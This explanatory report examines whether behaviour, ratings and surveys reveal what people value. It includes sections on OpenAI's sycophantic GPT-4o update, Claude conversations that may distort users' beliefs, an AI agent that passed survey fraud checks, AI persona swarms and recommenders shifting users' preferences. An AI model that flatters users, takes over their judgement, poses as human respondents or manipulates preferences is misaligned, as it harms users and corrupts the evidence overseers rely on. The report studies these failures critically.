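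The low overlap doesn't show that readers were wrong about their interests. About 65 per cent of clicks came from the app's headline sections, where readers could choose only from the stories displayed. A reader who selected science may have wanted more of it than those sections offered. The records also show only that someone opened an article, not whether they read it or were glad they did.

### Predicting enjoyment

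After watching a film they chose, people can say how much they liked it. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses data from MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films based on members' ratings. In 2023 and 2024, MovieLens asked members on its homepage how they expected to rate specific films they had not seen. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day later.

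| Forecast | Correlation with the later rating | How often it put two of a member's films in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| The member's own guess | 0.69 | 72% |
| Recommenders the researchers trained | 0.54 to 0.59 | 64% to 67% |
| MovieLens's own prediction | 0.34 | 56% |

Members' guesses explained about 48 per cent of the variation in their later ratings, while the site's predictions explained about 12 per cent. The guesses were also clearly better than the site's predictions at ranking each member's films. They ranked films better than the trained recommenders too, but that difference was not statistically significant. Only 77 members had rated enough films for the ranking comparison, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

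A member may know that a film's trailer was dull, or that a friend with similar taste loved the film. The recommenders can only use ratings, and they do best when they have many. Among the third of films with the fewest ratings, members' guesses had a correlation of 0.65 with their later ratings, compared with 0.41 for one of the trained recommenders and 0.13 for the site's prediction.

Members may have remembered their guesses and rated the films to match. Chen and colleagues could test this because in 238 cases a member had already rated a film, usually years earlier, but now said they hadn't seen it. The guess could not have influenced the old rating, yet the correlation between them was 0.67. The recommenders did at least as well on these films, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.73. Most of the films were old and popular, so the recommenders had plenty of ratings to work with.

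Another worry is that people mostly watch films they expect to enjoy. Members later rated about 10 per cent of the films they expected to give five stars, but only 0.6 per cent of those they expected to give one star. When the researchers weighted the rated films to resemble the unrated ones, members' guesses still performed better. The weighting corrects only for differences the researchers could observe.

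The recommenders in this study learned from ratings rather than clicks, so it doesn't directly compare watching people with asking them. Members had already rated other films, and the study shows that asking them about the film in question adds information. The later rating is also a self-report, which might have helped the members' guesses, since a generous rater will probably also guess generously. But the guesses still did better, by 0.63 to 0.47 at most, after the researchers removed the effects of each member's and each film's average rating.

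### Why the results differ

| | What people had to say | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries | General instructions for future choices | Their next choices | Past choices did slightly better |
| News app | Which categories interested them | Their clicks | Answers beat chance but missed a lot |
| Films | How they would rate one film | Their later rating of it | Guesses beat the recommenders on most measures |
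| Twitter | Whether they wanted more tweets like each one | The answers themselves | Ranking barely beat the latest tweets |

The studies partly disagree because they predicted different things. Past behaviour has an advantage in predicting what someone will do, because the same habits and mistakes will probably affect the next choice. But if the aim is to predict whether they will like the result, a record of what they did may leave out the most important information, which is how they felt about it. Ben's log is the best guide to whether he will scroll tonight, but he could probably predict better than the log whether he'll be glad about it tomorrow.

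The questions also differed in how specific they were. Film fans had to judge one film, while people writing instructions for an agent had to find a rule that covered lotteries they hadn't seen. To save effort, Chen and colleagues tried replacing a member's new guess about a film with their earlier guesses about other films, including similar ones. The earlier guesses didn't detectably improve the recommenders' forecasts, whereas the new guess improved them greatly. But specific questions are also the most work. Asking people about every lottery would mean having them make every choice themselves, and X can't ask a user about 1,700 posts each time they open the app.

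People's ability to answer also matters. Most film fans have years of practice giving star ratings, but few people have ever had to describe how they weigh a small chance of a large prize or how much sarcasm they want in the news. Help can make up for some of this inexperience, as the AI interviews and AI-written instructions did. A list of things to think about didn't help much, so people may need questions about concrete cases.

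Even a good question only helps if people answer it. MovieLens members ignored 98.8 per cent of the three million prompts they saw, and only about one in seven members who saw a prompt ever gave a guess. Using those guesses to describe the whole membership would run into the selection problem in Meng's formula.

A platform could instead combine the two methods, using existing records for most decisions and asking members only when it has few records. Adding members' guesses to all the recommenders' information cut the squared error of the forecasts by 26 per cent. The combination would work less well for values, because "How much does sleep matter to you?" is even more general than the questions people struggled with in these studies, and there is no later rating to show whether the answer was right.

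## What happened when AI systems learned from approval and user reactions?

A language model trained on people's approval learns to write new text that will earn more of it, whereas a ranking system based on a wrong interpretation of clicks can only rank existing posts badly. Developers can measure approval through upvotes in an online community, thumbs-up ratings on a chatbot's answers, or even the time someone spends reading. The model learns what people rewarded, regardless of why they rewarded it.

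### Copying what a community accepts

Developers often teach a language model what people prefer by asking annotators to compare pairs of answers. Most online communities can't pay for this, and outsiders may misjudge what an eating disorder support group would consider a good reply. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, instead treat the replies in a community's archive that members upvoted, shared or answered as evidence of what the community accepts.

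Their software first turns each accepted reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map, with similar texts close together. When a new post needs a reply, the software finds the 150 most similar earlier posts and gathers the accepted replies to them. It then scores each candidate reply by how densely those accepted replies cluster around it:

density = average of exp(−*d*² / 2σ²)

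Here *d* is the distance from the candidate to an accepted reply, and σ sets how quickly a reply's influence fades with distance. Suppose there are three accepted replies and σ is 1. A candidate at distances of 1, 1 and 2 scores 0.45, while one at distances of 2, 3 and 3 scores 0.05. The software labels the first candidate "preferred" and the second "dispreferred".

Gerard and Volkova then train a model on many such pairs, without anyone having to compare replies by hand. They use Direct Preference Optimization, a standard method that teaches the model to favour the preferred reply in each pair.

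The researchers tested the scores on pairs of replies from seven Reddit communities, on subjects from baking to history, where they knew which reply had won more votes. The denser reply was the more popular one in 57 to 72 per cent of pairs, depending on the community, and in 64 per cent on average. A model trained on large numbers of labelled pairs was right 65 to 80 per cent of the time, and 72 per cent on average, so density achieved nearly two-thirds of the trained model's advantage over guessing. Density was more accurate when members' votes were more lopsided. When the researchers compared each reply with a random sample of the community's replies, instead of replies to similar posts, average accuracy fell to 57 per cent.

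In this test, however, the archive included both the more and the less popular reply from each pair, without labels to distinguish them. The density score therefore measured how typical a reply was, and the result means that typical replies tend to get more votes. But a community may also value an unusual reply that corrects a mistake everyone else has made, and such a reply would probably get a low density score.

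Gerard and Volkova next applied the method where no labelled pairs existed. They trained Pythia, a small research model, for eating disorder communities on three platforms and for communities on the Russian social network VKontakte that document a conflict. Three other language models judged which of two replies was more relevant and sounded more like the community. The new model won 72 to 81 per cent of comparisons with the original Pythia, but only 54 to 59 per cent with a version trained just to imitate the community's posts, so most of the improvement probably came from imitation.

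Human experts also judged 200 of the examples. The language models agreed with the majority of experts 78 per cent of the time, though the experts agreed only moderately with each other. But Gerard and Volkova did not ask any of the judges whether a reply would help the person who received it. In some eating disorder groups, a reply could sound authentic and still encourage someone to skip meals.

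The method can also fail because a ranking always produces a winner, even when none of the candidates is a good reply. In one discussion, a member argued that the weight-loss drug semaglutide was not necessarily unsafe when pharmacies mixed it themselves. A real reply warned that nobody knew where the ingredients came from. There were two machine-written candidates. One was written as if by a pharmacist asking whether there was a shortage, and the other was a definition of the keto diet. The software ranked the definition higher, so the training data recorded it as the community's preference.

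Gerard and Volkova warn that the method reproduces a community's harmful norms and misinformation along with its good habits, and that a community can accept a post without endorsing it. People who read in silence or have left the community don't contribute to the archive, though the resulting chatbot may still affect them. The researchers advise against using the method across a whole platform, and regard it as a tool for analysis unless the community has consented and can get mistakes corrected.

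### A norm, a joke or good timing?

Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VASTU*, tested whether language models can recognise the comments a community values. They collected 75,000 comments written in 15 Reddit communities in 2016 and 2017. A comment counted as valued if its score (upvotes minus downvotes) was in the community's top 5 per cent, and as not valued if it was in the bottom 70 per cent. The test used equal numbers of each.

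| How the comments were classified | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Treating the least toxic comments as the most valued | 0.45 |
| Language model with written instructions | 0.62 |
| Small language model trained on labelled comments | 0.71 |
| Text classifier trained separately for each community | 0.74 |

The score of 0.45 means the software rated the valued comments, if anything, slightly more toxic than the others. Both language models did best when they were also given the comment being answered and a description of the community.

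The researchers read 150 comments that GPT-4o had misjudged. The model often rejected short, witty or profane comments, apparently because it treated effort and good manners as signs of value. It also missed in-jokes in gaming communities. In expert communities such as r/AskHistorians, it sometimes accepted comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong. Giving models an outline of Schwartz's values did little to help them identify valued comments.

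The comparison puts the models that worked from instructions at somewhat of a disadvantage. With basic instructions, they missed more than 80 per cent of the valued comments. But Goyal and colleagues asked them whether each comment was in the community's top 5 per cent. Someone who took that question literally would nearly always say no, though the right answer was yes for half of the comments.

These models also answered only yes or no, which lowers their AUROC. Suppose a model rarely says yes, choosing it for 20 of every 100 valued comments and 5 of every 100 others. Its AUROC from those answers is (0.20 + 0.95) / 2, or about 0.58. If it had given each comment a graded score and its scores followed bell curves, the same ability to tell the comments apart would give an AUROC of roughly 0.7. The small trained models also gave yes-or-no answers and still did better, so learning from a community's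 votes probably helps. But they had also learned in training that half of the comments would be valued. The models that worked from instructions were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, all much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

Even a model that predicted votes perfectly might not reflect what the community values, because votes also depend on how many people see a comment. If 1,000 people see one comment and only 100 see an equally good one posted at a quieter time, and 5 per cent of readers upvote each, the first gets 50 votes and the second gets 5. Early votes can then push a comment up the page, where more people see it. A model trained on the totals will learn to score the first comment as much better.

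In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026) tried to separate the effect of a post's wording from the effects of its timing and its author's reputation. Starting from 11 million posts in 100 Reddit communities, they compared posts in the same community whose authors had similar records, and adjusted for the day and hour. They estimated how wording changed a post's odds of reaching the community's top quarter by score. The table converts their estimates into rough probabilities for a post that starts with a 25 per cent chance.

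| What increases by one standard deviation | New chance of reaching the top quarter |
|---|---|
| Inviting discussion rather than asking for specific help | 32% |
| Ease of reading | 32% |
| Toxicity | 24% |
| Share of sentences that are questions | 19% |

Toxicity slightly reduced a post's chances here, but the valued comments in *VASTU* were slightly more toxic. Posts and replies may follow different norms, and the *VASTU* figure isn't adjusted for who wrote the comment or when.

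The penalty for questions shows how votes and values can differ. Someone with a broken computer has to ask a question, and members may be glad to answer it without thinking it deserves an upvote. A model trained on the votes would learn to avoid requests for help, even in a community that exists to answer them. Goyal and colleagues warn that what a community rewards may not be what is most valuable to its members or to society.

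In 2020, Reddit users could also pay to give a post an award. Mentioning money improved a post's chances of an award but had no clear effect on its votes, while words such as "very" and "really" were associated with more votes but fewer awards. A developer who trained on awards rather than votes would get a somewhat different picture of the same community. All these estimates assume that the researchers adjusted for everything important, but they did not measure the pictures in a post.

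The team also read the written rules of five communities. The rules mostly covered civility, formatting and what not to post. They included no advice to use numbers, comparisons or plans for the future, all of which were associated with higher scores. The researchers call this a "policy-practice gap". Five communities are too few to show how common the gap is, and the researchers had chosen the ones where their software predicted votes best. The gap may be reasonable, since rules mainly list what moderators will remove. A model would learn to avoid breaking the rules if trained on them, and to be popular if trained on the votes.

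Changing one feature of a comment at a time can help show what upvotes reward. *VALUESCOPE* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to rewrite Reddit comments to be, for example, more formal or more sarcastic while keeping their content. A second model, trained on real votes, then predicted each version's score. In the paper's illustration, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises the predicted score from 2 to 5. The researchers attribute the difference to formality because the topic and time of posting stay the same.

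This can separate a community's taste for sarcasm from its interest in a subject. But nobody voted on the rewritten comments, so the result depends on how accurate the model's predictions are. A taste for sarcasm is also a norm of style, which may have little to do with members' broader goals in life.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update made the model sycophantic, or overly agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

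At this stage of training, the model writes answers to prompts, and OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included changes involving the model's memory of users and more recent data.

To see how an extra signal can change a model's behaviour, suppose a user announces a plan to quit a steady job tomorrow and sell candles. The chatbot could reply in two ways:

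| | Score from the existing signals | Score from thumbs ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 8 | 5 |
| Flattering answer | 6 | 9 |

total reward = (1 − *w*) × existing signals + *w* × thumbs ratings

If *w*, the weight on thumbs ratings, is 0.2, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If *w* is 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Two changes that each had the same effect as adding 0.2 to *w* would both seem harmless when tested separately, but together they would make the flattering answer win.

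OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also increased sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. The company did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have been the clearest way to measure that signal's effect.

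Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's standard tests had generally looked good. OpenAI had also given the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions by people's ratings, their choices between answers and how much they use each version. These users seemed to like the update.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, thought the model felt slightly off. Sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI also had no launch test that specifically measured sycophancy. It chose to go with users' favourable reactions over the testers' vague unease, a decision it described a week later as "the wrong call".

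OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their ratings produces a more flattering model, and testing that model on their ratings makes it look like an improvement. Cernat's team found a similar problem with measures of phone use that shared the same faults. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model differently, comparing its behaviour with OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy, and with their own sense of a good answer.

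OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and hold back updates over problems with a model's behaviour, even when users reacted favourably. Its staff will therefore sometimes overrule what users appear to want. The company justified this by saying that it is responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly.

### How people rated conversations with Claude

OpenAI's account doesn't include figures on how often people approve of answers that could harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such approval in over 500,000 conversations with the chatbot Claude from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

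The researchers wanted to know whether a conversation might lead someone to false beliefs, to moral judgements that weren't really their own, or to actions that went against their values. They couldn't observe people's values in a transcript, so Claude classified each conversation by its potential for these effects and looked for signs that they had happened.

| What might be distorted | Example of the potential | Share of thumbs-up where the potential was moderate or severe | Share of thumbs-up where there were signs of actual harm |
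|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's suspicion that people are secretly watching them | Above average | Above average |
| Moral judgements | Claude declares a user's partner "toxic" and says to leave | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Claude writes romantic messages for the user to send word for word | Above average | Well below average |

This pattern makes sense if people can only give a low rating for a harm they have noticed. A user who believes their neighbours are spying on them may feel relieved when Claude agrees, and will have no reason to complain while the belief lasts. Someone who loses a friend after sending a message Claude wrote is more likely to see that something went wrong. In the conversations with signs of harmful actions, people wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

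But the low ratings may partly result from how the researchers identified harm. Expressions of regret were among the main signs they looked for, and people who regret following a chatbot's advice tend to rate it badly. The researchers would have missed users who were harmed but never returned to say so. The low ratings therefore don't show that thumbs-down buttons catch most of the harm to people's judgements and actions.

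Users may also have rated potentially harmful conversations highly for other reasons. Each rating covered a whole conversation, so users may have been responding to something else Claude said. The study can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The pattern was the same within every subject area, which counts against the explanation that people discussing their relationships are more generous raters than people trying to fix a program.

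A conversation with potential for harm may cause none. Someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message may know what they want to say and only need help with the words. Severe cases were rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, the most common severe kind, involving beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software.

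Claude's classifications add some error. More than 95 per cent were within one level of a human's rating, but this is a fairly lenient standard because the scale had only four levels, from "none" to "severe". The researchers also found no clear cases of distorted moral judgement in the December sample. If such cases were as rare among the rated conversations, their low approval figure may be based on very few people's ratings.

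The kinds of conversation people rated also seem to have changed. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. New versions of Claude came out at about that time, but people may also have become more willing to confide in it. Or better models may have made fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people left ratings to complain and personal conversations became a larger share of rated conversations. In that case, a developer who trained on the ratings each year would give personal conversations more and more influence without deciding to.

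Developers commonly use people's ratings to train a preference model, which predicts which answers people would prefer, and then use its scores as a reward signal to train the chatbot. Sharma's team tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to get a chatbot to make someone's judgements for them, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and checked which answers the preference model scored highest.

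Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest didn't greatly change the share that took over the user's judgement. This selection didn't make such answers much more common, though the raw ratings might have suggested it would, but it didn't protect users from them either. The AI grader that classified the answers was unreliable. It sometimes treated identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best", so the real differences between answers may be smaller than they appeared.

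### Learning from how people read

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that only 1 to 3 per cent of users rate a chatbot's answers. Suppose half of all users are satisfied, 2 per cent leave a rating, and the correlation between being satisfied and leaving a rating is 0.05. By Meng's formula, the ratings would overstate satisfaction by 0.05 × 7 × 0.5, or 17.5 percentage points.

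Everyone who reads an answer leaves some trace. Chang's team recorded these traces from 59 paid online workers, who chose topics they wanted to learn about and asked chatbots questions. Ten times a second, a website logged the mouse's position and used the webcam to estimate where the worker was looking. In 695 cases, workers saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred.

The researchers trained software to predict these preferences, then used its predictions to train eight small language models. Another AI model scored the small models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after this training.

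| Evidence used | Preferences predicted correctly | Average improvement in the trained models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the question and answers | 55% | 0.12 |
| Eye movements | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse movements | 63% | 0.35 |
| Eye and mouse movements | 64% | 0.19 |
| Workers' stated preferences | | 0.11 |

People tended to spend longer on answers they liked and to read further through them. Mouse movements were especially informative for long answers, because people had to move the cursor into the text box to scroll. Eye movements were more useful for short answers.

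The predictions were probably a little less accurate than the table suggests, because the team had picked the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the cases it later used for testing. With every measurement included, accuracy was 61 per cent instead of 64. That is still better than the 55 per cent from text alone, though guessing would be right half the time.

Training on people's mouse movements worked better than training on their stated preferences, but the comparison was uneven. The software's predictions came with a level of confidence, so training could give more weight to the clearest cases, while the workers' stated preferences had no such information attached. A fairer test would have asked workers how strongly they preferred each answer. Combining eye and mouse movements predicted preferences best but didn't produce the best models, so more accurate predictions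 don't guarantee better training.

The measured improvements also depend on the AI judge's accuracy, which the researchers checked by having people score one model's answers to 30 questions. The judge's scores rose by 0.47 points both after training based on text and after training based on eye and mouse movements. The human raters' scores fell by 0.41 points after the text-based training and rose by 0.38 points after the other training. These figures are uncertain because there were only 30 questions and the raters often disagreed. But if the judge missed a difference that large, its scores are weak evidence that one kind of training is better than another.

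Other researchers have trained models on the changes people make to AI drafts, their next messages in a conversation, and what they click or copy. An edit is more informative than a thumbs-down because it shows which words the user rejected. It may still reflect someone else's preferences, as when an employee makes a draft blander to satisfy a cautious manager. Longer activity histories could help reveal such reasons. Zhao and Yang's team, for instance, built an agent that looked for the motives behind people's computer use. But the team's reported scores measure the quality of the agent's descriptions of people, not whether an assistant that relied on those descriptions would serve them better.

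Reading time is similarly ambiguous. A reader may linger over an answer because it is interesting or confusing, and a model trained to hold people's attention might learn to ramble. That didn't happen in Chang and colleagues' experiment, where the models trained on mouse movements gave answers about 11 per cent shorter than before. But the workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and knew that the website was recording them. In ordinary use, the cursor might stay on an answer for ten minutes because the reader has left the computer.

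## Can the evidence be faked, or the people behind it changed?

Once a government or an AI system acts on a record of what people want, someone has a reason to tamper with that record. They may add fake people to it. Real people may also click and rate to steer the system, regardless of what they like. And a system can change what its users want, so even an accurate record of their preferences may partly reflect the system's influence.

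### A majority made of bots

In October 2023 the UK government held a public consultation that included a question about restricting sales of disposable vapes. It received 118,756 responses, of which officials judged 90,835 to be fraudulent, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). If officials had counted every response, 81.3 per cent would have appeared to oppose the restrictions. Of the responses they accepted as genuine, 79.6 per cent supported the restrictions (Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026)).

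If a share *s* of real respondents supports something and every fake respondent opposes it, the result is a tie when:

number of fakes = (2*s* − 1) × number of real respondents

Reversing a majority takes one more fake response than the margin between the two sides. With 27,921 genuine responses, about 16,500 fakes would have been enough, so whoever sent the bots used more than five times as many as necessary. A close result takes far fewer. If 1,000 people support a policy by 52 per cent to 48, adding 41 fake responses against it reverses the majority.

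On social media, each fake account can also count many times. Suppose 1,000 members of a forum each post once a day, 600 of them for a policy and 400 against. Twenty fake accounts that each post against it 15 times a day reduce support from 60 to 46 per cent of posts. An analyst who counts each account once would still get 59 per cent, but this wouldn't help against 300 fake accounts that post once each.

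Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, who studied the vape consultation, could not check the government's classification because officials withheld the data they needed. They also couldn't tell who had sent the responses. The Guardian attributed the responses to AI, but as Bot Mutiny points out, the researchers don't say what technology produced them. A simple script could have done it, since the responses contained no written answers and nearly all of them answered the same three multiple-choice questions.

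The government noticed the bot responses, excluded them and went ahead with the restrictions. Many were duplicates that arrived in quick succession from a few internet addresses. Maani told the Guardian that "what we can't catch, we don't know about". A more careful campaign might have gone unnoticed, so the known cases are probably cruder than the unknown ones.

### AI personas and fake consensus

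Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that AI could make fake participants much more convincing. They describe a "swarm" of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. Such accounts could join many communities and express the same opinion in each, worded to suit its members, so that people would see apparently independent strangers agreeing with each other.

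Fake accounts would distort any count of opinions, and they could also change what real people post. People take some of their opinions from what others seem to think, and those who feel outnumbered often keep quiet, as Zhao's study of Reddit found. Even if a moderator later deleted every fake account, the archive would still contain what real people wrote under the accounts' influence and lack what they decided not to write.

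Most of this is a forecast. In one documented case, Russia's Internet Research Agency used human staff to run a campaign on Twitter in 2016. Schroeder and colleagues cite research showing that 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and that it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that AI could remove the limits on cost and speed that held back such operations. A cheaper campaign could still fail to persuade anyone. Deepfakes also appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, though none of these cases was a swarm in the full sense.

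The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network publishes the same articles on hundreds of websites that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues infer that its main audience is the software that collects text for training language models. A developer who treats web text as a sample of public opinion could therefore mistake these copies for the views of many real people.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines the risks in Africa, suggests that the next step is more likely to be campaigns that combine people and AI than fully autonomous swarms, because effective influence still depends on people with local networks.

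### AI answers in surveys

Researchers often check traces against surveys, but AI can fill in surveys too. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answered online surveys as a consistent fictional person and passed nearly all the standard quality checks. Westwood also examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, averaging 1,599 respondents each, and found that between 10 and 52 fake answers would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead.

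Those numbers are small mainly because the race was close. By the formula above, 52 fakes can reverse a lead of about 3 percentage points in a poll of that size. The random error in such a lead is about 5 points either way, so the polls couldn't reliably show who was ahead even without fakes. But a coordinated campaign can push all its fake answers in the same direction, so averaging several polls doesn't cancel them out as it tends to do with random errors.

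*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey when someone gives it the link. To affect real research, an agent would also have to join a survey company's panel, build a believable history there and avoid the company's checks for suspicious accounts. The reply treats people asking a chatbot for help with an answer as a separate problem that needs different remedies. It also criticises Westwood for withholding the code, so that nobody could verify the results. The journal that published Westwood's article rejected the reply. Of the reply's five authors, one works for Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, and another used to advise the company.

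The evidence on how many AI agents take surveys is mixed. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 11 to 16 per cent of responses looked automated, compared with 1 per cent or less on every other platform. The automated responses looked more like they came from old-fashioned scripts than from language models.

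Prolific paid for that study and built the detection tool it used. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood objects that outside researchers can't test the tool. In Prolific's own trial, the tool recognised all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But the AI surveys came from only five systems, so the trial doesn't show how well the tool would detect others.

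*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found much higher rates. Between 6 and 41 per cent of participants failed its tests for AI agents, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4 per cent of people tested in person. If the tests catch every agent and people at home fail as often as people tested in person, about 4 to 40 per cent of participants were agents. But people hurrying through surveys at home may fail more often, which would make these estimates too high.

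The evidence on chatbot help is more direct. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers and matched them to 712,930 sets of answers they had submitted to more than 127,000 studies. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1 per cent of these submissions, and just 21 workers accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted ones.

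If 1 per cent of a survey's answers come from a chatbot, they can change a national percentage by at most one point. But individual surveys could have a much larger share, and questions about values are vulnerable too, since more than half of the assisted submissions included AI content in a subjective answer, such as an attitude or preference. The true rate of AI assistance may also be higher, because the researchers had no records from chatbots other than ChatGPT. But all the workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, so they may have relied on it more than the average Prolific worker.

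The same study gives a reason to doubt what people report about their own AI use. About 68 per cent of the observed workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. In a separate survey of 2,500 workers, only 11 per cent admitted to ever using AI on a study when asked directly, and a list experiment put the figure at 14 per cent. About 63 per cent of respondents used ChatGPT weekly. If these weekly users resembled the observed workers, at least 43 per cent of the whole sample had used it on a study. Some had probably forgotten pasting a single question into a chatbot, and promising anonymity would not help them remember.

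AI answers could also distort surveys in a particular direction. Some researchers ask language models to answer as members of the public instead of interviewing people, to save money. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that these artificial respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. If similar answers got into a values survey, the values of young and old people might appear more different than they are.

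A dishonest pollster can make up results without surveying anyone. The Axios journalist Neal Rothschild (2026) reports in *Synthetic everything is warping America* that in August 2026 a polling firm confessed to faking results in two prominent races, then called it a social experiment.

### Real people who coordinate

Organised campaigns supplied 665,989 of the 668,433 responses to an earlier UK consultation, on plain cigarette packaging. The number of responses depends heavily on how well a campaign is organised, so it's a poor guide to how many people agree, even though someone who sends in a prepared answer may agree with all of it.

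People run similar campaigns with likes and ratings. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. Readers on TikTok, for example, have organised to boost marginalised authors whose work they think the algorithm suppresses.

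Fedorova and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out when this helps. A platform can't ask everyone about everything, so it uses patterns in the ratings it has to estimate the missing ones. Weak patterns get lost in this process, so people with unusual tastes may receive popular recommendations they don't want.

A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose 100 readers love a bestseller, 4 love a niche book, and neither group has any interest in the other's book. Each reader's clicks, likes and comments give their favourite a score of 5. The strength of each pattern (its "singular value" in linear algebra) is then:

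strength = score × √(number of readers)

This is 50 for the bestseller and 10 for the niche book. If the platform ignores any pattern with a strength below 20, it recommends the bestseller to all 104 readers. Now suppose 40 of the bestseller's fans agree to interact with the niche book as well. The two patterns overlap, so the simple formula no longer applies, but we can still calculate the strength of the weaker one:

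| Score the 40 fans give the niche book | Strength of the weaker pattern | Who gets the niche book | Total value to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Nobody | 500 |
| 3 | 17 | Nobody | 500 |
| 4 | 21 | The 4 who love it | 520 |
| 6 | 27 | The 4 who love it and the 40 fans | 320 |

The last column counts 5 for every reader who gets the book they really love. A score of 3 is too weak for the platform to detect. With a score of 6, the platform infers that the fans prefer the niche book to the bestseller, so they lose recommendations they liked. A score of 4 helps the niche readers without hurting anyone.

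Fedorova and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. Coordination can improve total welfare without leaving anyone worse off if the platform has learned too little about a minority whose tastes are very different from the majority's, and the campaigners choose a boost between the two limits. Most campaigners don't know enough about other people's ratings to choose such a boost reliably.

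The researchers also simulated a campaign with data from the book site Goodreads. They altered the records of 80 per cent of the users who mainly read popular books, as if those users had boosted ten niche books and their authors, and then trained an AI recommender on the altered data. The intended readers got better recommendations, with little loss of accuracy overall. But few real campaigns could recruit 80 per cent of such a large group. A hostile group could also use the same tactic to bury a book.

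Even a successful campaign makes the data worse as a measure of what people value. In the example, the platform serves its readers better, but an analyst who used its records to study their tastes would conclude that 44 people are interested in the niche book when only 4 are.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Suppose a town has two libraries, one with 300 members and the other with 200. Every member borrows two books a month, so the library with more loans is also the one more people use. Then the council announces that it will close the library with fewer loans. If 60 members of the smaller library each take out five extra books that they never open, its loans rise from 400 to 700, and the larger library, with 600, closes.

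Before the announcement, the council could have compared the loans with a survey and found a perfect match. That result would have been correct, but it would not have shown whether the two would still match once people knew what depended on their loans. Nearly all the validation studies of posts, browsing and purchases have the same limitation, because the people in them had no reason to influence the result.

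Goodhart's law applies even if nobody means to deceive anyone. Training that rewards an AI system for approval will favour anything that earns approval, including flattery, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

### Changing what people want

A system can also earn approval by making people easier to please. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would become a believer if he did. Suppose one video is enough to convert him. He would rate each conspiracy video −100 before his conversion and +100 after it, and a feed without any scores 0. The value of showing him ten then depends on when we ask him:

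| Whose judgement counts | Value of ten conspiracy videos |
|---|---|
| Bob before he has seen any | −1,000 |
| Bob at the time of each video | +800 |
| Bob as a believer | +1,000 |

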